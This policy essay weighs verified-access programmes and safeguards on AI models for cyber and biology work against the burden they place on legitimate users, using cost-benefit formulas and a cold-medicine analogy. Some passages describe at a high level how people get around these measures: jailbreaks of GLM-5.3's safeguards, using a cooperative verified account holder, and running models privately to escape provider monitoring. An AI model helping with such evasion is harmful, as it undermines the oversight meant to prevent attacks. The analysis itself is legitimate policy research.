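Anthropic started with far fewer users. In April, about 40 organisations had access to Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model for security work, through an initiative called Project Glasswing. By early June, more than 200 companies and governments had access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). A separate Cyber Verification Program gave vetted professionals looser safeguards on the less capable Opus and Sonnet models.

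On October 6, Anthropic added the Mythos models to its verification programme and divided the programme into three tiers (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, sets out the terms.

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
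| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on power grids or bank transfer systems | Organisations | 25 | None |

Defense Access mainly requires an identity check, though applicants also describe their security work and confirm that they protect their accounts. Red Team Access also requires evidence of need. An established testing firm can qualify with one credential in its own name, such as an accreditation or a recent credit in the public catalogue of software flaws. An in-house team must document its company's security programme and its own skills, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant for Specialized Access.

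Approved users still face limits. Every tier prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with a stated malicious purpose, and Anthropic warns that members may run into blocks on permitted work. By default, approval covers only an organisation's own systems, so a penetration testing firm needs a second approval before it can use its access for clients.

### Life scientists

Biologists got their programme later. In August, Anthropic had only just enrolled the first participants in what became the Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government. Members use Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research, but the restrictions in other fields still apply. R&D World reported that at first only selected US organisations could join, by invitation. By November, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* was inviting life scientists to apply.

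The same August announcement offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions. To qualify, the head of a laboratory had to prove that they held a position at an academic or nonprofit institution. Anthropic could therefore verify that someone ran a real laboratory, but passing that check did not unlock biology on Fable. Anthropic evidently wanted more than proof of a job before lifting a safeguard against weapons.

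### How much work does approval restore?

Anthropic's test scores give a rough idea of how much verification would help. Fable and Mythos differ only in their safeguards, so the gap between their scores shows how much the safeguards lower performance. On a test of programming tasks, Anthropic reported 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1. Approval would thus restore about one task in twenty, even though an older model took over the cybersecurity tasks that Fable's safeguards interrupted. On a test of scientific tasks, version 5.2 scored 74.6% as Fable and 75.3% as Mythos. That difference means little, because the standard error on this test was around four points in September.

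These are averages over general tests. A penetration tester should gain much more than one task in twenty, since Fable redirects penetration testing by policy. A better measure would be the number of tasks the same professionals finish before and after approval.

It is also hard to tell how many people benefit. OpenAI's April figures of thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams were goals. Anthropic's guide gives target waiting times but no counts of approvals or rejections. In an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic aimed to answer every applicant within seven business days. The later targets are faster for Defense Access and slower for Red Team Access, where Anthropic says high demand is making reviews take even longer than the target. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait.

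A two-day wait is very long for a company that has just found an intruder in its network, though it is short for a planned project. Security teams can avoid the delay by applying before they need access, much as a household might keep cold tablets in a cupboard, but only if they know in advance that they will be blocked.

Readers would need to interpret even a published rejection rate carefully, because Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, so one person could account for several rejections.

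### The logbook and the verified account

The logbook is the pharmacy counterpart of an identity check. Signing it takes an honest buyer a minute or two. Methamphetamine producers got around it by recruiting other buyers or, like the ring in Tennessee, by using false IDs.

AI companies make false identities harder to use than pharmacies do. A pharmacist glances at a driving licence, whereas Anthropic requires the original document and may ask for a live selfie. OpenAI's hardware key protects a member's account from thieves. These measures don't stop a verified member from asking questions for someone else, as smurfs did when they bought tablets for other people.

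Recruiting helpers could be easier with AI. Purchase caps limited each helper to a few grams of cold medicine, so a methamphetamine producer needed a steady supply of helpers. No similar cap applies to exploits. An attacker may need only one cooperative account holder, and any number of other attackers can reuse the same answer. However, the account holder takes a larger risk than a smurf (a person recruited to buy cold medicine), because the provider can see both the request and the name on the account.

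The burden on honest users also grows with each AI provider they use, whereas one driving licence works at every pharmacy counter in the country. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu describes enrolling in OpenAI's programme and then applying separately to Anthropic's. Anthropic's approval does not carry over even between two accounts of the same company.

### The prescription and the proof of profession

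Red Team Access is closer to a prescription. The evidence from cold-medicine restrictions seems to favour this kind of check, since meth labs declined by at least half under Mississippi's prescription-only rule but stayed numerous in the states that relied on tracking purchases.

But the rule probably worked because a producer would have had to deceive a health professional again and again, under a real name, for small amounts. Prescribers probably weren't screening out producers by checking who needed the medicine, since many Mississippians got their prescriptions by phone or fax and anyone can claim to have a blocked nose. Much of the rule's effect would then have come from the trouble it caused, and it caused patients the same trouble. An attacker who wants AI access, however, has to get verified only once.

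Anthropic asks for evidence that is harder to fake than a cold. It wants links to public registries and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually won't be enough. But these documents mostly show that a tester is competent. A certified tester can still attack a company that never agreed to be tested, and an applicant's confirmation that every test will have permission is a promise about future behavior.

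A doctor also has little to gain from the sale of the tablets, whereas AI companies both sell the restricted product and decide who may have it. Axios observes that selective access lets them make money from hacking tools while keeping those tools away from criminals. It is hard to say which way this biases their decisions, because revenue is a reason to admit more customers, while fear of being blamed for an attack is a reason to turn away anyone unusual. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. According to its guide, a rejected applicant's remedy is to apply again.

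### What a provider can see and a pharmacist cannot

After a sale, a pharmacist can't tell whether the tablets end up in a bathroom cabinet or a drug lab. An AI provider runs the model itself, so it can examine each request, block some of them and close the account. This is an advantage over both the logbook and the prescription, because the provider can admit people on modest evidence and correct its mistakes later. Without that control, a two-day turnaround for Defense Access would be reckless.

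Monitoring has gaps, however. The provider sees the code a model writes but may not see where someone runs it. OpenAI notes that it has less insight into users who reach its models through another company's platform, and may restrict their access to the permissive models for that reason. Closing an account also doesn't stop someone from using the answers they already have. The provider has many chances to notice an intrusion that needs hundreds of requests, but designing something biologically dangerous might need only a few, which is a good reason to vet biologists more strictly at the start.

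Providers can also give users a model's results without giving them the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products in which Mythos works in the background and the customer receives only a suggested patch or an alert. This is like a pharmacist handing over a single dose to be swallowed at the counter. A hospital's security staff may need only the patch or alert, and they get it without qualifying for Mythos themselves.

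Such a product is much less useful to researchers who want to ask their own questions. It also carries risk, because anyone who reads a report of a flaw learns where the flaw is. The protection therefore depends on customers scanning only their own code.

### Who is left out

Requiring AI users to prove they need access is hardest on people without an institution, just as prescription rules for cold medicine were hardest on people without a doctor. Independent researchers can apply to Anthropic for Defense Access, but Red Team Access is closed to individuals, including freelance penetration testers. A small firm without a recognised credential must have been registered for at least a year and employ two certified testers. A lone specialist who has just started a business may therefore not qualify, even if they do the same work as an approved competitor.

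Students have a similar problem. A university can apply as an organisation and then decide whom to include. Students who apply alone need a paid subscription, an identity document and some security work to describe, and they still cannot get the offensive tools. They may therefore need experience before they can use the tools that other people are now using to gain it.

The early members were mostly well connected. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names 17 companies, of which eight were banks or investment firms and most of the rest were large technology and security companies. Axios reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Starting with banks is defensible, because a successful attack on one would hurt many people. But a large bank already has a security department, and the strongest tools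 may be more useful to a town's water utility without one.

Access outside the United States has depended partly on the US government. In June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, and promised in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that later expansions would also include organisations overseas. The government then imposed export controls. When it lifted them, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. In September it limited Mythos 5.1 to US organisations too while it negotiated wider access.

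The rules have since loosened, and the current guide accepts national identity cards and does not reserve the lower two tiers for Americans. Location can still count against an applicant, because Anthropic considers the local legal environment, the risk of diversion and the risk that a government could compel an organisation to share its access. Anthropic is also more cautious with companies that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These worries about misuse are sensible, but an honest security firm can do nothing about the ones that arise from its location.

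Both companies have answers to the charge of favouritism. Fouad Matin, a cybersecurity researcher at OpenAI, told Axios that nobody should be "in the business of picking winners and losers". OpenAI plans to rely on objective criteria, automate the checks and widen access as verification improves. It has also committed $10 million in usage credits to security teams, and Anthropic has committed $35 million to groups that protect open-source software. Credits help people who can't afford the models, but someone who fails verification still can't get access.

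Automated criteria should at least make personal connections matter less. They could also make exclusion more rigid, because someone with an unusual career can explain it to a human reviewer but not to a form. Anthropic's faster tier shows that broad access is possible when the check is light, but it does not serve people whose legitimate work resembles an attacker's.

### What applicants reveal

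Verified AI users hand over much more information than buyers who sign a pharmacy logbook. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content*, a critical blog post, compares Anthropic's checks to banks' checks on customers, in which unusual activity attracts extra scrutiny. Offensive security work always looks unusual, so people who do it can expect scrutiny to continue after they have verified their identity.

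The prompts and answers that Anthropic keeps for 30 days are more sensitive than the identity documents. A security team's records may describe unrepaired weaknesses in someone else's systems, so they would be very useful to a thief.

The storage requirement at first shut out some of the most careful customers. In April, Anthropic's application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations whose contracts prevented Anthropic from storing their data. By July, Anthropic let them set up a separate workspace with storage turned on. Since October, organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos have been able to keep it for internal work in the verification programme.

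Under the customer-cloud system Anthropic is preparing, automated monitoring can still check the records, but by default the customer does any human review. This protects trade secrets well, but it is weaker against a dishonest customer, who would be reviewing the evidence of their own misuse, so the initial vetting matters more.

Identity records can also be used for purposes that users did not agree to. If Anthropic had checked its users' passports before the June export controls on foreign nationals, which also covered Mythos 5 according to DIGIT, it could have kept the service running for Americans and shut out everyone else within hours. A government that knew this might find it easier to order such controls.

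## Do AI restrictions prevent misuse or move it elsewhere?

Someone who fails a provider's checks can look for help elsewhere. Another company may offer a similar model with looser safeguards. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it without a provider's permission. Search engines, textbooks and people with the right skills may also help. A restriction prevents harm only if these alternatives work less well than the blocked model, or if the person doesn't bother with them.

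Suppose 100 people want an AI model's help with a cyberattack. Ten would succeed with the unrestricted model, six with the best open-weight model and two with only a search engine. The unrestricted model's uplift over the search engine is eight attacks. But if a restriction sends all 100 people to the open-weight model, it prevents only four attacks. The provider would record 100 blocked people whether the restriction prevented eight attacks or four.

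In general, let *N* be the number of people who want to misuse a model, *H* the average harm of a successful attempt, *p* the share who would succeed with the model, and *q* the share who succeed after the restriction has sent them elsewhere. The harm avoided is

*N* × *H* × (*p* − *q*).

People who give up count as failures in *q*, so a restriction can do some good even when an equally capable alternative exists. Mississippi's prescription rule similarly reduced the number of labs even though shops across the state line sold the same tablets.

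### How far behind the alternatives are

Nobody has measured *q* for any AI restriction. Researchers have measured how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones, which gives a rough idea of how long a restriction can matter. In October 2026, Barry put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI. The leading open-weight model on Epoch AI's index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

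The lag in general ability is shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score. On December 3 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, but the lag grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model appeared.

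Britain's AI Security Institute tested two earlier open-weight models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short security tasks, GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a model almost seven months older. The institute had measured lags of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed. Epoch AI's later figure, from different tests, does not show that the gap is still narrowing.

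The size of the lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not, so the private figure may be a better guide to performance on new tasks.

A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability when the leading models improve quickly. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its British counterpart tested several models on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. According to CAISI, Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5.

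### What defenders can do with a few months

If the alternatives catch up, a restriction only gives defenders more time. Suppose a new model would enable ten serious attacks a month, and open-weight models match it after six months. A restriction that works perfectly until then prevents 60 attacks. If defenders do nothing with the six months, attacks then start at ten a month and the restriction prevents no more of them. If defenders fix enough flaws that attackers can later manage only six attacks a month, the restriction continues to prevent four a month after open-weight models have caught up.

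The clearest example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations in April. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic concluded that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks without human help. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, and has an interest in showing that its own caution was worthwhile, but a head start of about five months is roughly consistent with the independent measurements.

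The number of flaws found is still a poor measure of the benefit. Some of them would have been found without Mythos, and a flaw remains dangerous until users install the patch. Publishing a patch can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. In an October study listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox patches into working attacks on six releases before users had received the updates, for about $1,000 each. Defenders therefore need enough time to find the flaws, write the patches and get them installed.

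Z.ai also delayed its release, but by much less. It held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August and gave selected security partners early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). Two weeks is enough time to test a model and perhaps warn a few software companies, but very little time to repair software that hospitals or power companies update a few times a year.

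A restriction that delays attacks is less useful if it also keeps defenders from using the extra time. If a classifier stops both an intruder and the programmer who would have repaired the flaw, attacks start later but the software is no safer when they do. Wrongly blocking security professionals therefore burdens them and leaves everyone else less protected.

The delay also recurs, because developers keep releasing better models. If they restrict each new one and the lag stays at six months, misusers always get new abilities six months late. Their abilities still grow as fast as everyone else's, but society always has six months' notice of what attackers will be able to do, which helps only if somebody acts on it.

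### A model weakened before release

Once a developer has released a model's weights, it can't monitor users, close accounts or withdraw the model. Users can also remove safeguards that the developer trained into the model. But a developer can leave a dangerous ability out before the release, as Moonshot tried to do with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed its model getting better at exploiting software flaws during training, which it had not intended. Moonshot traced the ability to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in a later stage of training. It removed both but kept ordinary programming tasks. It then compared the released model with a version trained without these cuts, using its own test of how well models write attacks for recently disclosed flaws in real software. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says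 it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's scores for two other open-weight models.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (predecessor) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, released version | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (rival) | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

With the data removed, the model scored 9.5 percentage points lower, losing about a sixth of its gain over its predecessor, Kimi K3. All four scores are multiples of one in 21, so the test probably had only 21 tasks. The two versions would then differ by two tasks, which could easily be due to chance. The released model's improvement over Kimi K3 would be ten tasks, which is much harder to explain by chance. The released model is clearly far better at writing attacks than its predecessor, but it is much less clear that removing the data made a difference.

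An attacker who could not get the version that solves 90.5% of tasks could instead download DeepSeek's rival model, which solves 85.7%, so the cuts reduced what attackers could obtain by at most about five percentage points, or one task. An attacker who tried both released models might lose even less.

Moonshot aimed only to keep an open release from extending what the most capable models can do in cybersecurity, not to make the model harmless. It says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. But those models have safeguards and monitoring that the downloaded Kimi lacks, so it can still give attackers something new even if it only matches a closed model. A better baseline is the best model that attackers could already download. By Moonshot's scores, K3.1 Pro passes that test too, falling just below DeepSeek's model, though it would have scored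 just above it without the cuts.

Removing training data avoids a classifier's false alarms, but it weakens the model for every user, including security teams. Moonshot argues that open models help defenders, for example by checking old code that rarely gets a security review. Some of the ability Moonshot removed would have been useful for that work. The published comparison covers only attacks, so it does not show how much defenders lost.

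### What novices gained from AI in a laboratory

Restricting what a model says about biology can prevent misuse only if the model would have helped the person misusing it. Anthropic has argued that AI could help more than the internet does, because a model can answer questions as problems come up and supply practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing. A model's good exam scores can't establish this, since someone with excellent instructions may still be unable to carry them out in a lab.

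Hong and colleagues (2026) tested the idea directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either mid-2025 AI models or only the internet. The tasks were a core set of techniques that have both legitimate and dangerous uses. The researchers preregistered their design, had independent judges assess the results, and fixed their analysis before learning who had been in which group. It is the largest public trial of its kind.

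AI made no significant difference. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers pooled these results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial shows that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. It is much weaker evidence against a moderate effect, because so few people in either group finished. If AI had truly doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of finding a statistically significant difference. A doubling would matter a great deal if the technique could be used to start an epidemic.

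Developers' later assessments are more worrying, but they concern different people and tasks. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it thought the underlying model could probably speed up well-resourced teams of experts. In the exercise supporting that assessment, biologists wrote plans but did not handle cells. A model could quite possibly save experts weeks of planning and still do little for a beginner who keeps contaminating the samples. The models are also a year newer than those in the trial, so its result may no longer hold even for novices.

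The trial measured uplift, meaning how much more the models helped people than the internet alone did. Restricting those models could have prevented at most that much uplift among such users. The benefit of a restriction today is the uplift over whatever a blocked user would use instead, which now includes open-weight models. Going by the general lags that Epoch AI and Raschka report, open-weight models as good as the ones in the trial have been free to download for months. A new trial could measure the remaining uplift by adding a group that uses the best open-weight model. If that group did as well as people using an unrestricted closed model, restricting the closed model would prevent little.

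### Blocked accounts

Developers do find people who seem to be misusing their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including cyberattacks, surveillance, fraud and biology. In each case, Anthropic used what it learned to improve its safeguards and, where appropriate, shared information with authorities and other companies.

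The biology section contains five case studies. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that in one, Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible and better able to evade immunity. Other cases involved bird flu, the family of viruses that includes smallpox, and toxins from venom.

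McPhillips (2026) reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that the people involved were working scientists, and that Anthropic could not be certain whether they meant harm or were doing legitimate research. Some had hidden the purpose of their work and evaded regional restrictions. That is suspicious, but a scientist in a blocked region would have a reason to hide even if the research were harmless. In 30 days of activity, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts that might be concerning.

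The count of 35 doesn't show whether the scientists had dangerous intentions, in which case blocking them may have been very valuable, or whether the blocks were false positives.

Even when the user is a known wrongdoer, blocking a request does not show that harm was avoided. A working scientist can write a grant application without Claude or get help from another model or a colleague, and the laboratory could keep running without a writing assistant. In this case, the funding agency might have rejected the proposal anyway. Blocking help with a hard step in the experiment would be more likely to matter, because fewer people could provide that help instead.

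The figures for cyberattacks also don't show whether restrictions prevent misuse or move it elsewhere. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing only cases with enough detail to study, and found that attackers were using AI in later and more complex stages of their operations. A banned attacker may have already completed the attack, opened another account or switched to a model that nobody monitors. Counts of refused pharmacy sales have the same limitation, since a refused buyer could send someone else to another shop.

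Bans could still prevent more than refused purchases did, because an investigation can expose a whole operation. To find out, developers would have to track what happens after a ban. They could count how many banned users return under new names, and share records with other companies to see how many turn up there. Police and security firms could check whether the attacks continued. The public would learn much more from these figures than from a larger number of bans.

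### Why substitution may be weaker than in the drug trade

Imported methamphetamine works as well as the domestic drug, but an older or weaker AI model doesn't work as well as a stronger one. In a long attack, even a somewhat weaker model can fail completely. An intruder who gets through 17 of 32 steps may never reach the data worth stealing, so the difference between completing 17 steps and 28.5 could determine whether the attack does minor or severe harm.

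Large drug producers also had to learn only once how to make methamphetamine without pseudoephedrine, whereas developers of open-weight models have to catch up again each time a better closed model appears.

The methamphetamine trade also had the money to move, because millions of regular customers paid for its new factories and smuggling routes. People who want to build biological weapons have no comparable customer base. Some of them may be isolated and easily discouraged, and each would have to find a suitable model, get it running and then do difficult laboratory work. A lone attacker resembles the small drug producers who could not travel or organise. This argument doesn't apply to governments, which have money and staff, or to cybercrime, which is profitable.

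Developers can strengthen a restriction by acting together. In April, AISI saw exceptional jumps in hacking ability from both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both companies limited some of their models' security abilities to vetted users. If only one had done so, attackers could have used the other company's model.

### Why it may be stronger

Smugglers have to make every gram of a drug and carry it over the border, but a developer has to release an AI model only once. After that, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and nobody can recall the copies. Once an open-weight model can do what a restricted one does, misusers anywhere can use it from the first day. The methamphetamine market, by contrast, took months to recover after the DEA closed two big suppliers in 1995.

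Smurfing raised the price that producers paid for cold tablets, but a substitute AI model can cost less than the one it replaces. In AISI's tests, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with a Claude Opus model and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 got about as far as the older of the two Opus models tested.

Open-weight models do little to prevent misuse. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, but the same attempts failed against Claude models with safeguards. Attackers who switch to open-weight models may therefore face fewer refusals, though the models they use may be somewhat less capable.

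Attackers who switch to privately run AI also escape observation. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals who run an agent privately could use it to manage whole teams of hacking agents. No provider would see the requests. Blocking pharmacy sales left police with fewer leads, and an AI restriction could likewise make attackers harder to find by moving them from a service where the provider can identify them to a computer that nobody monitors. The restriction could then leave the amount of misuse unchanged and make it harder to stop.

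Uren (2026) argues that progress in open-weight models makes the debate over restricting Mythos moot. That would follow if delaying access had no value, but defenders used the delay to search critical software and got results. The argument depends on the claim that attackers could already do the same work with the models they had. When Uren was writing, in June, the leading open-weight model was GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

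In cybersecurity, then, attackers can probably replace most of a restricted ability within about six months. There is much less evidence for biology. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind in biology too, but AISI warns against applying its cybersecurity results to other fields, and no trial has compared what open and closed models let people do in a laboratory. Six months may also be less useful for preparation in biology, because a software company can repair a flaw in days, while a new vaccine usually takes much longer to develop, test and distribute. Still, a successful biological attack could do so much damage that delaying the risk by six months might be worthwhile even if nobody used the time to prepare.

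## How can burden and prevented misuse be put on one scale?

A broad safeguard can keep biologists from getting answers every day, while the attack it guards against may never come. To decide whether the safeguard is worthwhile, a developer has to compare the burden on users with the misuse prevented, which nobody measures in the same unit. Splitting each side into factors shows which guesses matter most, though it doesn't remove the guesswork.

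A restriction does good only if someone would have succeeded in misusing the model, the restriction stops that person, and the person finds no other way. Legitimate users lose the difference between the full answer and what they get instead. Some of them also spend time and money on verification.

### The formula

The benefit of a restriction in a year is

*A* × *s* × (1 − *m*) × *H*,

and the burden is

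*L* × *f* × (*V* − *W*) + *K*.

| Symbol | For an AI model | For cold medicine |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | Attempts at misuse that would succeed without the restriction | Labs that would operate without the rule |
| *s* | Share of those attempts that the restriction stops | Share of those labs that lose their supply |
| *m* | Share of the stopped attempts that succeed another way | Share that find another supply |
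| *H* | Average harm of a successful attempt | Average harm done by a lab |
| *L* | Legitimate requests | Purchases for colds and allergies |
| *f* | Share of legitimate requests blocked | Share of those purchases that the rule prevents |
| *V* | Value of the full answer | Value of pseudoephedrine to the patient |
| *W* | Value of the fallback, or zero after a refusal | Value of a nasal spray or other substitute |
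| *K* | Cost of verification | Cost of queues, identity checks and doctors' visits |

The restriction is worthwhile if the benefit exceeds the burden. The two are equal when the average harm per successful attempt is

*H*₀ = (*L* × *f* × (*V* − *W*) + *K*) ÷ (*A* × *s* × (1 − *m*)).

This is the break-even harm. If a typical attack does more damage than *H*₀, the restriction pays for itself.

The blocked share *f* has to include every legitimate request that the classifier stops, including those that Anthropic's false positive figures leave out, such as requests from authorised penetration testers. The fallback's value *W* can be negative, for example if a developer secretly weakens an answer and a researcher spends a week acting on it.

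Using averages for *f* and *V* can badly understate the burden. Suppose one request in a hundred comes from a biologist, who values an answer at $100 and gets blocked 80% of the time. Everyone else values an answer at $1 and gets blocked 0.1% of the time, and nobody gets a fallback. The true loss is about 80 cents per request. Multiplying the average block rate (0.9%) by the average value ($1.99) gives less than 2 cents, because the people who are blocked most often also value answers the most. The burden therefore has to be calculated for each group separately and then added up.

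### Boxes of cold medicine per lab

Mississippi's prescription-only rule allows a simpler comparison, without prices, of how many fewer boxes of pseudoephedrine people obtained for each lab incident the rule prevented. According to GAO's figures, the number of boxes sold or prescribed fell from 748,743 in 2009, the last full year before the rule, to 191,008 in 2011, the first full year under it. Lab incidents fell from 960 to 321 over the same period. These drops of 557,735 boxes and 639 incidents work out to about 870 fewer boxes for each incident avoided.

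This ratio assumes that Mississippi would have had 960 incidents again in 2011 without the rule. Its neighbours' counts changed a great deal over those two years, so the table shows what the ratio would be if Mississippi's count had changed in proportion to one of theirs.

| Mississippi without the rule | Expected incidents in 2011 | Incidents avoided | Boxes per incident avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
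| Same as Tennessee | 1,495 | 1,174 | 475 |
| No change from 2009 | 960 | 639 | 870 |
| Same as Arkansas | 441 | 120 | 4,700 |
| Same as Louisiana | 412 | 91 | 6,100 |

For Arkansas, the expected number of incidents is 960 × 308 ÷ 671 = 441, which is 120 more than the 321 that police reported. Alabama's decline gives a ratio between those of Arkansas and Louisiana.

The choice of neighbour changes the ratio by a factor of almost 13, and the choice of starting year can matter even more. If the incident counts start from 2010, when the rule was in force for half the year, the Arkansas ratio rises to about 19,000 boxes, and the comparison with Louisiana implies that the rule prevented no incidents.

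The statistical studies of Mississippi are a better guide than any one neighbouring state, and they suggest that the rule cut labs by half to three-quarters. If that holds for 2011, the rule prevented 321 to 963 incidents, which is one for about every 1,740 boxes at the low estimate and every 580 at the high one.

Errors in the data push the ratio in both directions. The drop in boxes would probably be larger if Walmart's missing sales were included. If police left out a quarter of 2011's incidents because of the lapse in cleanup money, the simple ratio rises from 870 to about 1,050.

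On the other hand, the ratio's count of patient burden includes boxes that would have gone to labs. Removing the 19.5% of boxes that the DEA thought producers diverted lowers the ratio to about 645. The ratio also counts patients as having gone without the medicine if they bought it across the state line, and counts a lab as prevented if it moved to Tennessee.

Whether preventing one lab justifies burdening the buyers of 870 boxes depends on how large the burden is per box. In the choice experiment in *Willingness-To-Accept Pharmaceutical Retail Inconvenience*, people valued the inconvenience of a prescription requirement at $14.17 a box and that of behind-the-counter sales at $9.68. Mississippi already had behind-the-counter sales, so the prescription requirement added the difference, $4.49 a box. At that rate, the burden per incident avoided is about $3,900 using the simple ratio, $2,600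 to $7,800 using the statistical studies, and $27,400 using the Louisiana comparison.

Removing the chemicals from an ordinary lab costs $2,500 to $10,000. GAO also cites an Indiana police agency's estimate that officers' time and equipment can cost more than $2,000 per lab. Avoiding these costs could be enough to cover the burden under the statistical studies' estimates. It could not cover a burden of $27,400, but avoiding one $50,000 decontamination or one serious burn would.

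So the rule plausibly paid for itself, but the evidence is weak. The $4.49 is the difference between two uncertain figures. If their errors are independent, the plausible range runs from slightly below zero to almost $10, and doctors' charges would be extra. Many incidents also involved only dumpsites or abandoned glassware, which do less harm than a working lab in someone's kitchen.

### An AI example with invented numbers

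No developer has published enough data to fill in the formula for an AI model, so all the numbers in this example are invented to show how the formula works.

A classifier checks ten million legitimate cybersecurity requests a year and blocks 2% of them, or 200,000. A full answer is worth $5 to the user and the fallback is worth $3, so users lose $400,000. Verification costs another $100,000, which brings the burden to $500,000.

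Without the classifier, 100 attacks would succeed each year. The classifier stops 80 of them, but three-quarters of those 80 succeed with another model, so it prevents only 20. If an average attack does $50,000 of damage, the benefit is $1 million, twice the burden. The benefit would equal the burden if the average damage were $25,000 per attack.

| Change to the example | Attacks prevented | Yearly burden | Break-even harm per attack |
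|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | $500,000 | $25,000 |
| Users get a refusal and no fallback | 20 | $1,100,000 | $55,000 |
| The fallback is worth $4.50 | 20 | $200,000 | $10,000 |
| The fallback is worth $4.50 and also helps attackers, so 85% of stopped attacks succeed anyway | 12 | $200,000 | $16,700 |
| A narrower classifier blocks 0.5% of legitimate requests and stops 70 attacks | 17.5 | $200,000 | $11,400 |
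| 95% of stopped attacks succeed another way | 4 | $500,000 | $125,000 |

If each attack does $50,000 of damage, the restriction's burden outweighs the damage it prevents in two of these cases. In one, users have no fallback, which more than doubles the burden. In the other, 95% of the attacks the classifier stops succeed another way, so it prevents only four of the 80 it stops.

A better fallback usually helps, but attackers get it too. In the example, improving the fallback saves users $300,000 and each attack does $50,000 of damage, so the improvement is worthwhile if it lets through no more than six extra attacks. In the fourth row, it lets through eight, so it does more harm than good even though the break-even harm fell.

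Narrowing the classifier saves users $300,000 and lets through 2.5 more attacks, so it is the better choice only if an average attack does less than $120,000 of damage. If an average attack did $1 million of damage, the wider classifier would be better. A developer who expects very large harm therefore has a reason to block many requests that are probably innocent, as Anthropic did with biology on Fable 5.

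### Where to set the threshold

The same reasoning can set the score at which a classifier starts to block. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), which is about how security teams choose which alerts to investigate, gives the standard rule. A team should act when the probability of a real attack is at least

cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

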